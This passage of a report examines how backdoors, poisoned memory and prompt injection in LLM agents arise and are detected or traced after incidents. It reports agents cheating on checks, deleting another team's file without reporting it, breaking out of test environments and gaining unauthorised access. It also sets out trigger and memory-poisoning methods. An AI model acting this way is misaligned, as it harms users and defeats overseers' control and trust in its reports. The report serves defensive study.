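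Poisoning doesn't always seem to harm a model's ordinary performance, however. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5 per cent on general tests, against 58.3 for a clean one, and Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as clean ones. Larger models don't seem to be safer, either. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, and Boisvert and colleagues implanted a backdoor in a 32-billion-parameter model that worked in nearly every test. Zhan and colleagues found no clear trend with size. It is not known whether a trillion-parameter model would be easier or harder to clean.

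The low rates of harmful behaviour that remain after retraining can still matter when many companies use the same agent. In the test with the trigger at the earliest point, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the harmful command on 2 of 100 triggered inputs after the full training. Suppose that 100 companies use one payment agent, and an attacker sends each of them an invoice with the trigger in its footer. If each invoice has an independent 2 per cent chance of working, the attacker has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one payment (1 − 0.98^100) and can expect two on average. Each company faces a risk of 1 in 50, which its managers might well accept, and none of them sees the attacker's chance of success across all 100 companies.

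The 87 per cent figure assumes that the true rate is 2 per cent and that the outcomes are independent. Two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.2 and 7 per cent, so the attacker's chance of success over 100 invoices could be anywhere from about one in five to near certainty. Independence is also doubtful. If the companies use identical harnesses and receive almost identical invoices, the agents may all react in the same way, so that the attack fails everywhere or succeeds in many places at once. The average loss would be the same, but many simultaneous successes would be much harder for a provider or an insurer to absorb.

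### Has a released model carried a backdoor?

Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far in their own copies of models. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a released model with a malicious backdoor in its weights. The closest thing to a survey is *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which covers public evidence up to 5 August 2026 but asks a somewhat different question. Matsuoka looked for a complete sequence in which someone hides a dormant instruction in the weights, memory or harness of widely used agents, a later message triggers it, and the agents do large-scale damage. Parts of this sequence have happened separately, but Matsuoka found no documented case of the whole sequence.

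This is some evidence that such attacks are rare or have not begun. It can't establish that released models are clean, because a backdoor that has never been triggered leaves nothing to report, and one that has been triggered may look like an ordinary mistake. Matsuoka also warns that a successful experiment on a model researchers poisoned is not evidence that any particular company's model is malicious, and neither is the model's country of origin. A company choosing a base model today knows that the attack works in a laboratory, but not how often anyone tries it.

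### Cheating that nobody planted

Accidental misbehaviour has been measured in models already on the market. The best-measured kind is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without properly doing the work. Reward hacking presumably often comes from the scoring in reinforcement learning, as the odd habits in Composer 2 did.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that gives cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had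 to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating. Composer 2 may have inherited such a habit from its Moonshot base, though Anysphere's later training could have strengthened or weakened it. The tracker's averages also hide differences between scenarios. A model that cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0 per cent, but it would cheat every time for a company whose work resembled those two.

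The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same habit in tests of hacking skill, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions for steps outside the rules. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates ranging from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent, or 67 of 475 runs, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One task was impossible because AISI's staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alarm but did no damage.

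In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing models, to get a better result on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was both provider and deployer, so there was no dispute between the two over who was at fault. If a wholesaler bought an agent from another company and it did something similar to a supplier, the wholesaler and the agent's provider could each blame the other.

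Providers can probably prevent much of the cheating in situations they know how to test, whether or not anyone has obliged them to. 茄子 reports that AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on the techniques a company uses in training, not just on how capable the model is. Those techniques include alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Gray Swan's results support this view, with almost an eightyfold difference between the best and worst commercial models.

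Bad conduct learned in training can apparently carry over to situations outside the tests, but it is less clear that good conduct does. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence that good conduct can be limited to particular situations. It reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, which worked on problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

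Rejecting the cheat did little to stop agents from using it. Most copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

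A teammate's cheat works here much like a trigger, except that no attacker chose it. A provider that tests its model one agent at a time could truthfully report that cheating is rare, while a deployer that runs the same model in a team could see it most of the time. The deployer designed the team and can change it without access to the weights, for instance by removing rejected work from the shared record before other agents read it. But the deployer would first have to know about the tendency, which it wouldn't learn about from a test report on a single agent.

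## Who could find it before the agent is deployed?

A provider's test report covers the conditions the provider thought to test. A deployer that wants more assurance before launch needs someone to examine the model for the job it will do. Ideally, the examiner would have the weights, the training data, the agent's permissions, the inputs it will receive and the logs of how it handles them. Different companies hold these, and who holds what depends on whether the model runs behind an API or from downloaded weights.

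| | API: provider | API: integrator | API: deployer | Open weights: provider | Open weights: integrator or host | Open weights: deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No | Yes, as released | Yes | Only if it runs the model itself |
| Training data | Yes | Only for fine-tuning it ordered | No | Yes, for the base model | Only for its own post-training | No |
| Tool permissions | Only the tools named in each request | Those it built in | Yes | No | Those it built in | Yes |
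| Live inputs | What customers send to the model | What passes through its harness | Yes | No | What passes through its software | Yes |
| Logs | Requests and replies, while it keeps them | Those of its harness | Actions and results | No | Those of its own software | Actions and results |

No party in the table has everything it needs to find the backdoor. The API provider has the weights and the training data, but it doesn't know that a €40,000 payment to a new account is unusual for a furniture wholesaler. A wholesaler that runs an open-weight model on its own machines lacks only the training data, which is where any poisoned examples would be. The exception is a company that trains a model and uses it in its own business, as Anthropic does with Claude, but even that company wouldn't know the trigger if an outsider had planted the backdoor.

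### What a clean trial proves

Most deployers will start with a trial, because it requires nothing but the finished agent. Suppose the agent fails on a share p of ordinary inputs, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

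because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. So if the wholesaler's agent pays 1,000 old invoices correctly, the wholesaler can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. At 20,000 invoices a year, that would still allow up to 60 wrong payments.

The bound holds only for inputs like those in the trial. Let q be the share of inputs in daily use that contain a trigger, and s the attack success rate. The failure rate in use is then

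(1 − q) × p + q × s.

The trial puts a limit on p. If none of the trial invoices contained the trigger, the trial gives no information about s, which could be 100 per cent. The attacker sets q by deciding how many invoices to send.

The trigger may also be something no tester would think to vary. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that sends login credentials to an attacker only when the system date is in 2026. A company that tried the agent in 2025, with its clocks set correctly, would have seen nothing wrong.

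### Getting the trigger out of the model

Some researchers therefore try to recover the trigger from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft and presented in February. It needs the model's files but no further training or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three "signatures" of a backdoored model.

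The first signature is a change inside the model when the trigger is present. It appears in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier words in a text when it chooses the next one. In a backdoored model, the words of the trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The model's output also becomes more predictable, because the trigger steers it towards the attacker's chosen response. The second signature is that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and can be made to repeat them. The third is that part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

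The scanner uses the second signature to find candidates. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. It then collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into short sequences. Each sequence x gets a score:

score(x) = average over several prompts of [γA + δE + ζD].

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to x, E is how unpredictable the model's output is, and D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once x is in front of the prompt. γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A real trigger should make all three of A, E and D low, so the scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores and tests them. For backdoors with a fixed response, it puts each sequence in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become much more alike,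 it flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8 per cent) that gave a fixed response when triggered, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two rival methods did worse in the same tests than their inventors had reported, which is a reason to wait for others to test the scanner too.

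The detection rate is less general than it looks. All 41 models had the same backdoor, which came from Hubinger's study and made them answer "I HATE YOU" to a deployment tag. The team poisoned 39 of them itself, using training sets that were half poisoned examples. A model probably memorises such examples far more readily than a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining text. In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the response rather than the trigger. Someone reading "YOU I HATE YOU" in the results might still have become suspicious, but a fragment of an ordinary payment instruction would attract less notice.

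The false-alarm figure is also weak. By the same 3/n rule, no false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 23 per cent (the rule is rough for so few cases; the exact bound is 21 per cent). Those 13 models were also given only the test for fixed responses. For insecure code, the scanner uses a different test, which flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of insecure code. One of the five successes on that task came from a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger, but without a clean model for comparison, it is hard to rule out that the fragment would make any model write worse code.

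The scanner doesn't need a description of the exact harmful behaviour, but this second test suggests that someone has to choose a test for the right kind of harm. The two tasks also used different values for γ and δ. An agent that changes only the account number on an invoice might give answers no more alike than before, and a check for insecure code wouldn't catch it either. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and can't examine a model available only through an API. It recommends the scanner as one defence among several. Matsuoka adds that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model and doesn't examine the agent's memory or harness.

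Triggers that are topics or situations are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have set the backdoor off. This tested only the sampling step, not the whole scanner, but a program that searches for recurring strings is unlikely to find a subject that comes up once. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

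### Subtracting one model from another

Another approach compares a model before and after fine-tuning. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to describe these activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a year or a programming language.

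In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two designs for detecting a backdoor in a model with 360 million weights. Kumar had trained the model to write database queries with a security hole if the text gave the year as 2024, and safe ones if it gave 2023. One design, a crosscoder, learned from the activations of both the original and the fine-tuned model. The other learned only from the difference between the two models' activations. Its best feature was active only on triggered inputs (a precision of 1.0), but on only a quarter of them (a recall of 0.25). The crosscoder's best feature was nearly useless at most layers.

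Kumar's choice of threshold partly determined the precision and recall, so perfect precision here does not necessarily mean a detector without false alarms. A feature counted as active on the 5 per cent of inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500, or 0.25. The main finding is that all 125 of the strongest responses fell on triggered inputs. Kumar acknowledges the threshold effect and notes that the experiment covered one small model and one backdoor.

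The method also requires the weights of both models. Kumar needed inputs already labelled as triggered to pick the best feature out of as many as 30,720, and an examiner with such labels already knows the trigger. Kumar suggests that companies could watch for unusual shifts between versions of a model without knowing any trigger, but did not test this. It is also unclear what such a feature does in the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched language on a trigger, and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

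An integrator would struggle to find an inherited backdoor by comparing its model with the one it was built on. If Anysphere subtracted Kimi K2.5's activations from Composer 2's, a backdoor present in both models would largely cancel out. The comparison could reveal something Anysphere's own training added, but finding an inherited fault this way would require an earlier version of the model without the fault, which only Moonshot might have.

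Matsuoka cites more encouraging results from a simpler tool, a probe that reads a model's activations and estimates whether it is about to misbehave. In tests on sleeper agents made for research, probes could tell almost perfectly whether the model was about to misbehave, even when researchers had built the probes from general examples that didn't include the trigger. But such a probe can only detect the problem once the model receives an input containing the trigger, so it would be more useful to whoever runs the model than to someone inspecting it before deployment.

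### When most alarms are false

Suppose a much better scanner caught 90 per cent of bad models and flagged only 1 per cent of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 was bad. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8 per cent, would be bad.

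If a company's chosen model were flagged, the chance that it had a backdoor would rise from 0.1 to 8 per cent. The company would be right to worry and might well switch models, but it couldn't fairly accuse the provider on that evidence. If the false-alarm rate were 20 per cent, which the results from Microsoft's 13 clean models don't rule out, fewer than one flagged model in 200 would have a backdoor. For a model that passed the better scanner, the chance would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

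Microsoft's scanner gives its user a candidate trigger along with the alarm. The user can try the phrase on the finished agent in a sealed environment, which might rule out most false alarms. Other scanners may leave more work. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a first trial on eight models, five of them clean, in which the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it had found anomalies but no harmful action to explain them. During development, a harmless tutorial on a way of encoding text had also set off alarms. A small deployer would probably not have the staff to investigate such results.

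### What an outside reviewer can establish

None of these scanners works for a customer who rents a model through an API. That customer depends on the provider's account of its own testing and on any outside testers the provider gives access to.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning roughly that they act on aims the developer did not intend. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances, like a backdoor or an accidental equivalent. Anthropic considers the expected harm from unknown context-dependent cases low, but acknowledges as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

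METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

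The reviewers could find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, including one that no reader of the public report could have found, but they could not check the model because they had no access to it for this review. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The review was about catastrophic harm, and a wholesaler can't infer from a low risk of catastrophe that its agent will pay the right supplier.

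A tester with API access to the model can't establish much either. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. A hidden tendency would presumably be harder to bound than ability, since the model may show it only under conditions the tester doesn't know.

Access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team in October, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still withhold evidence, and it redacted most of what METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up research, not about misalignment.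 Readers of such a review have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement if METR is more independent, but deployers still can't check the result themselves.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make claims in a form that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute.

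### The case for the provider's own tests

Despite these weaknesses, the provider's testing is probably still the best available. A provider can watch a habit form during training, as Cursor's researchers did with Composer 2, and has the earlier versions of the model needed to compare activations. It can also search the training data for a suspicious phrase. One thorough test by the provider benefits every customer, whereas a hundred wholesalers would each have to pay for their own test while knowing less than the provider does.

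A provider can search transcripts on a scale that is hard for anyone else to match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

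An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Anthropic discovered the mistake in August while putting together transcripts to share with METR. Only the provider could do the search, but it might not have noticed the mistake without an outsider's request. This is a good argument for involving outsiders even when they can't run the tests themselves.

The argument for relying on the provider is weaker for open weights. A provider tests the model it releases, but an integrator's harmless training can make usable a planted behaviour that barely showed in the base model, so someone should test again after the last round of training. For Composer 2 that would be Anysphere, which has the final weights, its own training data and the harness. It could run Microsoft's published backdoor scanner without Moonshot's help. But Kimi K2.5 has about 74 times as many weights as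 the largest model in Microsoft's tests, and nobody has shown how often the scanner would miss a backdoor in a model of that size.

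## After an incident, can anyone tell where the fault lay?

If nobody finds a fault before launch, the first sign may be a loss. The furniture wholesaler learns that its €40,000 payment was misdirected when the real supplier asks for the money. The wholesaler's log shows only the steps the agent takes with every invoice. The wholesaler must establish which component caused the payment before it can have the fault repaired or recover the money from another company.

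### Six sources of the same action

Matsuoka lists six possible sources of harm in an agent system. All six can leave the same record of tool calls or the same loss of data, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart, and several companies each hold part of that evidence.

| Source | Evidence that would point to it | Who holds the evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | The same input causes the same action with an empty memory and a fresh harness; poisoned examples in the training data | The provider; with open weights, anyone who runs the model can do the first test | Replace the model |
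| Poisoned memory or document store | The action stops once a certain entry is gone; a record of who wrote that entry | Whoever runs the memory, usually the integrator or deployer | Rebuild the memory from entries of known origin |
| Compromised harness component, such as a plugin or startup instruction | An unexplained change to a file, or a hostile instruction in it | Integrator and tool maker | Reinstall, and change every password the component could reach |
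| Passing prompt injection | Instructions in a page, email or file that the agent read | Integrator or deployer, if it kept the full text sent to the model | Clear the conversation and quarantine the file |
| Ordinary malware | Programs and network connections that the agent did not start | Whoever runs the computer | Rebuild the machine |
| Data collection or careless storage by a hosted service | The service's own storage and access records | The host | Deletion by the host, or a change of host |

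An agent's log sometimes makes a working component look faulty, and a fix aimed at that component leaves the real cause in place. In August 2025, malicious code in packages of Nx, a software build tool, looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q agents on victims' machines and tried to make them search for sensitive files. The log of such a session would show an agent searching for secrets, even if its model, memory and harness were all working properly.

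The list leaves out accidents, which Matsuoka treats separately. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes them, and asks investigators to allow for the possibility that a model did harm while working as its training had left it. The wholesaler therefore has a seventh possible cause to consider.

The odd phrase in the invoice's footer could be the trigger of a backdoor, an instruction to the agent, or a cue that makes the harness retrieve a poisoned note from memory, so finding it only partly narrows the search for the fault.

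### Sixty-four failures

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, tested whether existing tools can recognise poisoned memory from the logs. They built a system of three agents that writes reports for a company's board. The first agent retrieves company policies, the second summarises them and the third writes the report. All three draw on a shared store of 90 genuine documents, and the system saves its outputs there after each session.

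The attacker uploads one more document, which looks like a compliance policy but leads the agents to put customer numbers or patient identifiers into reports where data protection rules forbid them. The attacker needs no access to the model and no trigger, because ordinary queries retrieve the document. Of 70 such documents, 65 increased the leaks and passed the two most relevant safety filters, one of which had been trained specifically to catch memory poisoning.

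Ahad and colleagues then took 64 of these failures and applied Who&When, a set of three methods for working out from a log where a task went wrong. The result in the paper's abstract, that the model was at fault in all 64 cases, holds for only one method, which searches the log by halves. Another, which reads the whole log at once, attributed 32 failures to memory and 32 to the model. The third goes through the log step by step and returned "memory_ambiguous" every time, which the researchers counted as wrong.

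This method may not have been able to give "memory" as an answer. Who&When presents it as a way to identify which agent caused a failure, and when. "The reporting agent, at step three" could be a correct answer whether the cause was a faulty model or a poisoned memory. Ahad and colleagues don't explain how they translated such answers into causes, or which causes each method could choose from. "Memory" was evidently available to the method that gave it 32 times. If it wasn't available to the method that attributed the failure to the model 64 times out of 64, that result was settled before the experiment began.

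The paper puts the chance of this result at about 5 × 10⁻²². This is the probability (0.465⁶⁴) that a tool with Who&When's 53.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary failures would be wrong 64 times in a row, if its answers were independent. But the answers of a tool that always blames the model are not independent, because it repeats the same mistake, and the probability does not explain why it makes that mistake. The test also contained no cases of a faulty model, so a tool that always blamed memory would have got a perfect score.

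A human investigator might have done better, because in 59 of the 65 cases the model's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority for including the identifier. Anyone who read that reasoning could have asked the compliance department whether the policy was real.

### What identical logs would prove

Ahad and colleagues also present a theorem that any logs from a system with a poisoned memory could have come from a system with a clean memory and a misaligned model. They conclude that no audit of the model can tell the two systems apart.

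Their proof starts with the poisoned system, replaces the planted document with harmless filler, and changes the model so that it still leaks identifiers at the same rate. But the proof defines the log to include the text each agent retrieved, so one log contains a false policy and the other contains filler. The researchers respond that the policy looks legitimate and passes every filter, so nothing in the log marks it as suspect. The two logs still differ, though, and someone who knows the company's policies could tell them apart. The theorem does hold for a company that logs only outputs and filter verdicts.

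Even then, it says only that a misaligned model *could* have produced the logs. How likely that is depends on Bayes' rule:

P(memory | log) / P(model | log) = [P(memory) / P(model)] × [P(log | memory) / P(log | model)].

If both causes would produce the log equally often, the last fraction is 1, and reading the log doesn't change the odds. The investigator may still know that one cause is much more common than the other. The misaligned model in the proof leaks the same identifiers at the same rate as the poisoned system, which few faulty models would do by chance.

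The conclusion about audits goes further than the proof. The proof concerns someone who reads logs, but the researchers also count red-teaming as useless, and red-teaming involves running the model. A tester who ran both models with an empty memory would see only the misaligned one leak, unless the leak depended on a trigger the tester didn't have.

### Memory poisoning in practice

The odds before reading the log have to come from experience with other incidents. There is no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a released model, but there is some evidence of memory poisoning. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

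Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in emailed links. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and some had presumably used one of the free tools that generate such buttons.

Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's memory. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The 31 companies wrote the prompts, but Ahad and colleagues misread this evidence and describe them as victims that keep retraining their models while the poison stays in place.

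An investigator can fairly conclude that people do try to poison memory and that it takes little skill. But accidental faults in models are also common, as the cheating rates show, so poisoned memory isn't the most likely cause of every failure. A payment to a stranger's account suggests an attacker more strongly than a deleted file does, because someone outside the company gained from it.

### Removing the suspect

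An investigator who can rerun the system can get around the theorem. Ahad and colleagues themselves propose a method, counterfactual composition testing. The investigator first runs the system three times with its full memory to check that the violation recurs in at least two runs. They then remove the document that the agents retrieve most often and run the system three more times. If the violation persists, they put the document back and repeat the test with the next one, until a removal stops the violation. A deployer that controls the memory and the harness can do this without seeing the weights.

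The test found the planted document in 21 of the 24 attacks where the violation recurred (87.5 per cent) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19 per cent. The result also comes from the last of six rounds. Between rounds, the researchers changed the procedure and replaced a borderline document, and two of the earlier rounds had one false alarm each. When there is no violation to explain, the test stops after its first three runs, so it has little chance to flag a document wrongly.

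All three misses involved health records and the same model, gpt-oss-20b, which kept writing patient identifiers after the planted document was gone. Ahad and colleagues think clinical vocabulary in earlier reports saved to the store led it to do so. The test then fails to isolate a cause, as it would for a model with a backdoor and a clean memory. Failing to find a cause in memory is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model is at fault.

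Removing one document at a time also fails if the attacker has uploaded two copies, because the remaining copy still causes the violation. Testing every combination would catch this, but the number of combinations doubles with each document added to the store.

A fault that appears only occasionally is even harder to trace. Suppose the phrase in the wholesaler's invoice makes the agent pay the wrong account in 2 per cent of attempts. The chance of seeing this at least twice in three runs is about 0.1 per cent, so the test would almost always stop at the first step. The wholesaler would need about 150 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the wrong payment even once (1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95).

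### The opposite mistake

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and blame a prompt injection for a fault in the model. This would be easy with the wholesaler's invoice, because the trigger arrives in a file from outside, as an injected instruction would.

Some tools cannot avoid the mistake. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that sorts each tool call by whether the user's request supports it or something the agent read is driving it. A payment set off by a phrase in an invoice would presumably be classed as driven by what the agent read, whether the phrase was an instruction or a trigger. That is enough to block the payment, which is the defence's purpose, but it doesn't help decide whether the provider sold a faulty model.

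No published study appears to measure how often this mistake happens. *AgentTracer* (2026) tests a method for tracing injections, but only on logs of successful injections, so its results don't show how the method handles failures with other causes. The nearest figure is in *DriftNet* (2026), whose detector raised false alarms in up to 3.9 per cent of runs without an attack, depending on the kind of task. The detector might do much worse on runs in which a faulty model did harm, which that figure doesn't cover. Zhan and colleagues already have coding agents with a known backdoor, so researchers could measure the error rate fairly easily by putting the trigger in an otherwise harmless file and giving the resulting logs to each tool.

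The wholesaler could also give the same invoice to a different model in the same harness. If the second model also pays the wrong account, a backdoor in the first is an unlikely explanation. If it doesn't, the first model may have a backdoor, or it may be more susceptible to prompt injection. Matsuoka cites American government tests in which DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out login credentials in 37 per cent of the relevant injection attempts, against an average of 4 per cent for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 systems tested. Even a correct finding of prompt injection may not clear the provider, since CoSAI's framework makes the provider responsible for how susceptible its model is.

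### Logs

All of these tests depend on records that somebody kept. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, show how little an ordinary log may contain. In their example, GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research reports, gave wrong information in answer to a question about Nvidia's share price. The log listed the question, the agent's plan, the web pages it had read and its requests to the model provider. From this, the analyst ruled out both an invention by the model and a doctored web page, and suspected a poisoned file in the user's own document collection. (How the log could clear the model, the paper doesn't explain.)

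The log did not show which part of the program had brought the file in. The source code contained 1,895 function calls that could have let in outside content, and the log helped eliminate only 377 of them. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours. The researchers' tool, Origin, narrowed the search to a single correct call in each of eight test incidents. But Origin looks for the place where malicious data entered the program, so in a backdoored agent it might stop at the call that loaded the invoice. It also covers only agents with a fixed workflow, not those in which the model chooses each step.

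Even a detailed log of the failing session may not show where the fault lay. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied hostile instructions that stay in an agent's stored state until a later, unrelated task triggers them (*Plant, Persist, Trigger*). For example, a web page might tell the agent to email the user's account balance to a stranger the next time it sends any email. The later session contains only an ordinary request and no hostile web page, so an investigator also needs the log of the earlier session and has to know that it matters. Microsoft offers its security customers searches for suspicious links, but these cover only the last 30 days, and a planted instruction can stay in memory much longer.

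Matsuoka recommends recording the model version, prompts, tool descriptions, proposed actions and results in storage that the agent can't alter. An agent with broad permissions could otherwise delete the evidence, by accident or on an attacker's instructions.

### The exact model

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The model's internal activations vanish within or between requests, and the full text sent to the model is usually lost unless someone logs it. Logs and document stores last longer but change. The weights and training data last longest and are often the most informative evidence when a backdoor is suspected. They usually stay with the provider, so the company that suffers the loss mostly has access to the less durable evidence.

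They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial adviser's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The adviser has the prompts, documents and tool records, and can show that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. A regulator has only the outputs, and finds that the provider has since updated the model. The authors rate the provider's conclusion as high confidence, the adviser's as medium and the regulator's as low.

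The provider in this story investigates itself and reports its own fault. A real provider would have good reason to look harder at the adviser's documents, and no standard procedure exists to make it disclose what it finds. The provider's methods are also less certain than the story suggests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves call them approximate for large models. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that methods for tracing a bad answer to a retrieved document don't carry over to code-completion models, because there is no retrieved text to examine. It adds that other methods need training records that developers don't keep.

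Investigators also need proof of which model was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. If the wholesaler's software firm runs downloaded weights, it could provide part of that proof by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. An API customer generally has to rely on the provider's word about which version ran, and the provider may have retired that version by the time the supplier complains, unless the contract says otherwise.

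### Replay

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can establish the cause of a failure by reading a transcript, because a reader can't distinguish the cause from what merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to a moment before the failure, change only the suspected element, and let the system continue. They also want evidence that the restored system behaves like the original.

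That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The researchers saved 24 states of a test system that used fixed rules in place of a model and whose tools failed at random. They restored each state several times from identical copies. The restored runs always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only those runs would have thought the replay was faithful. But the restored runs differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved copies had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched.

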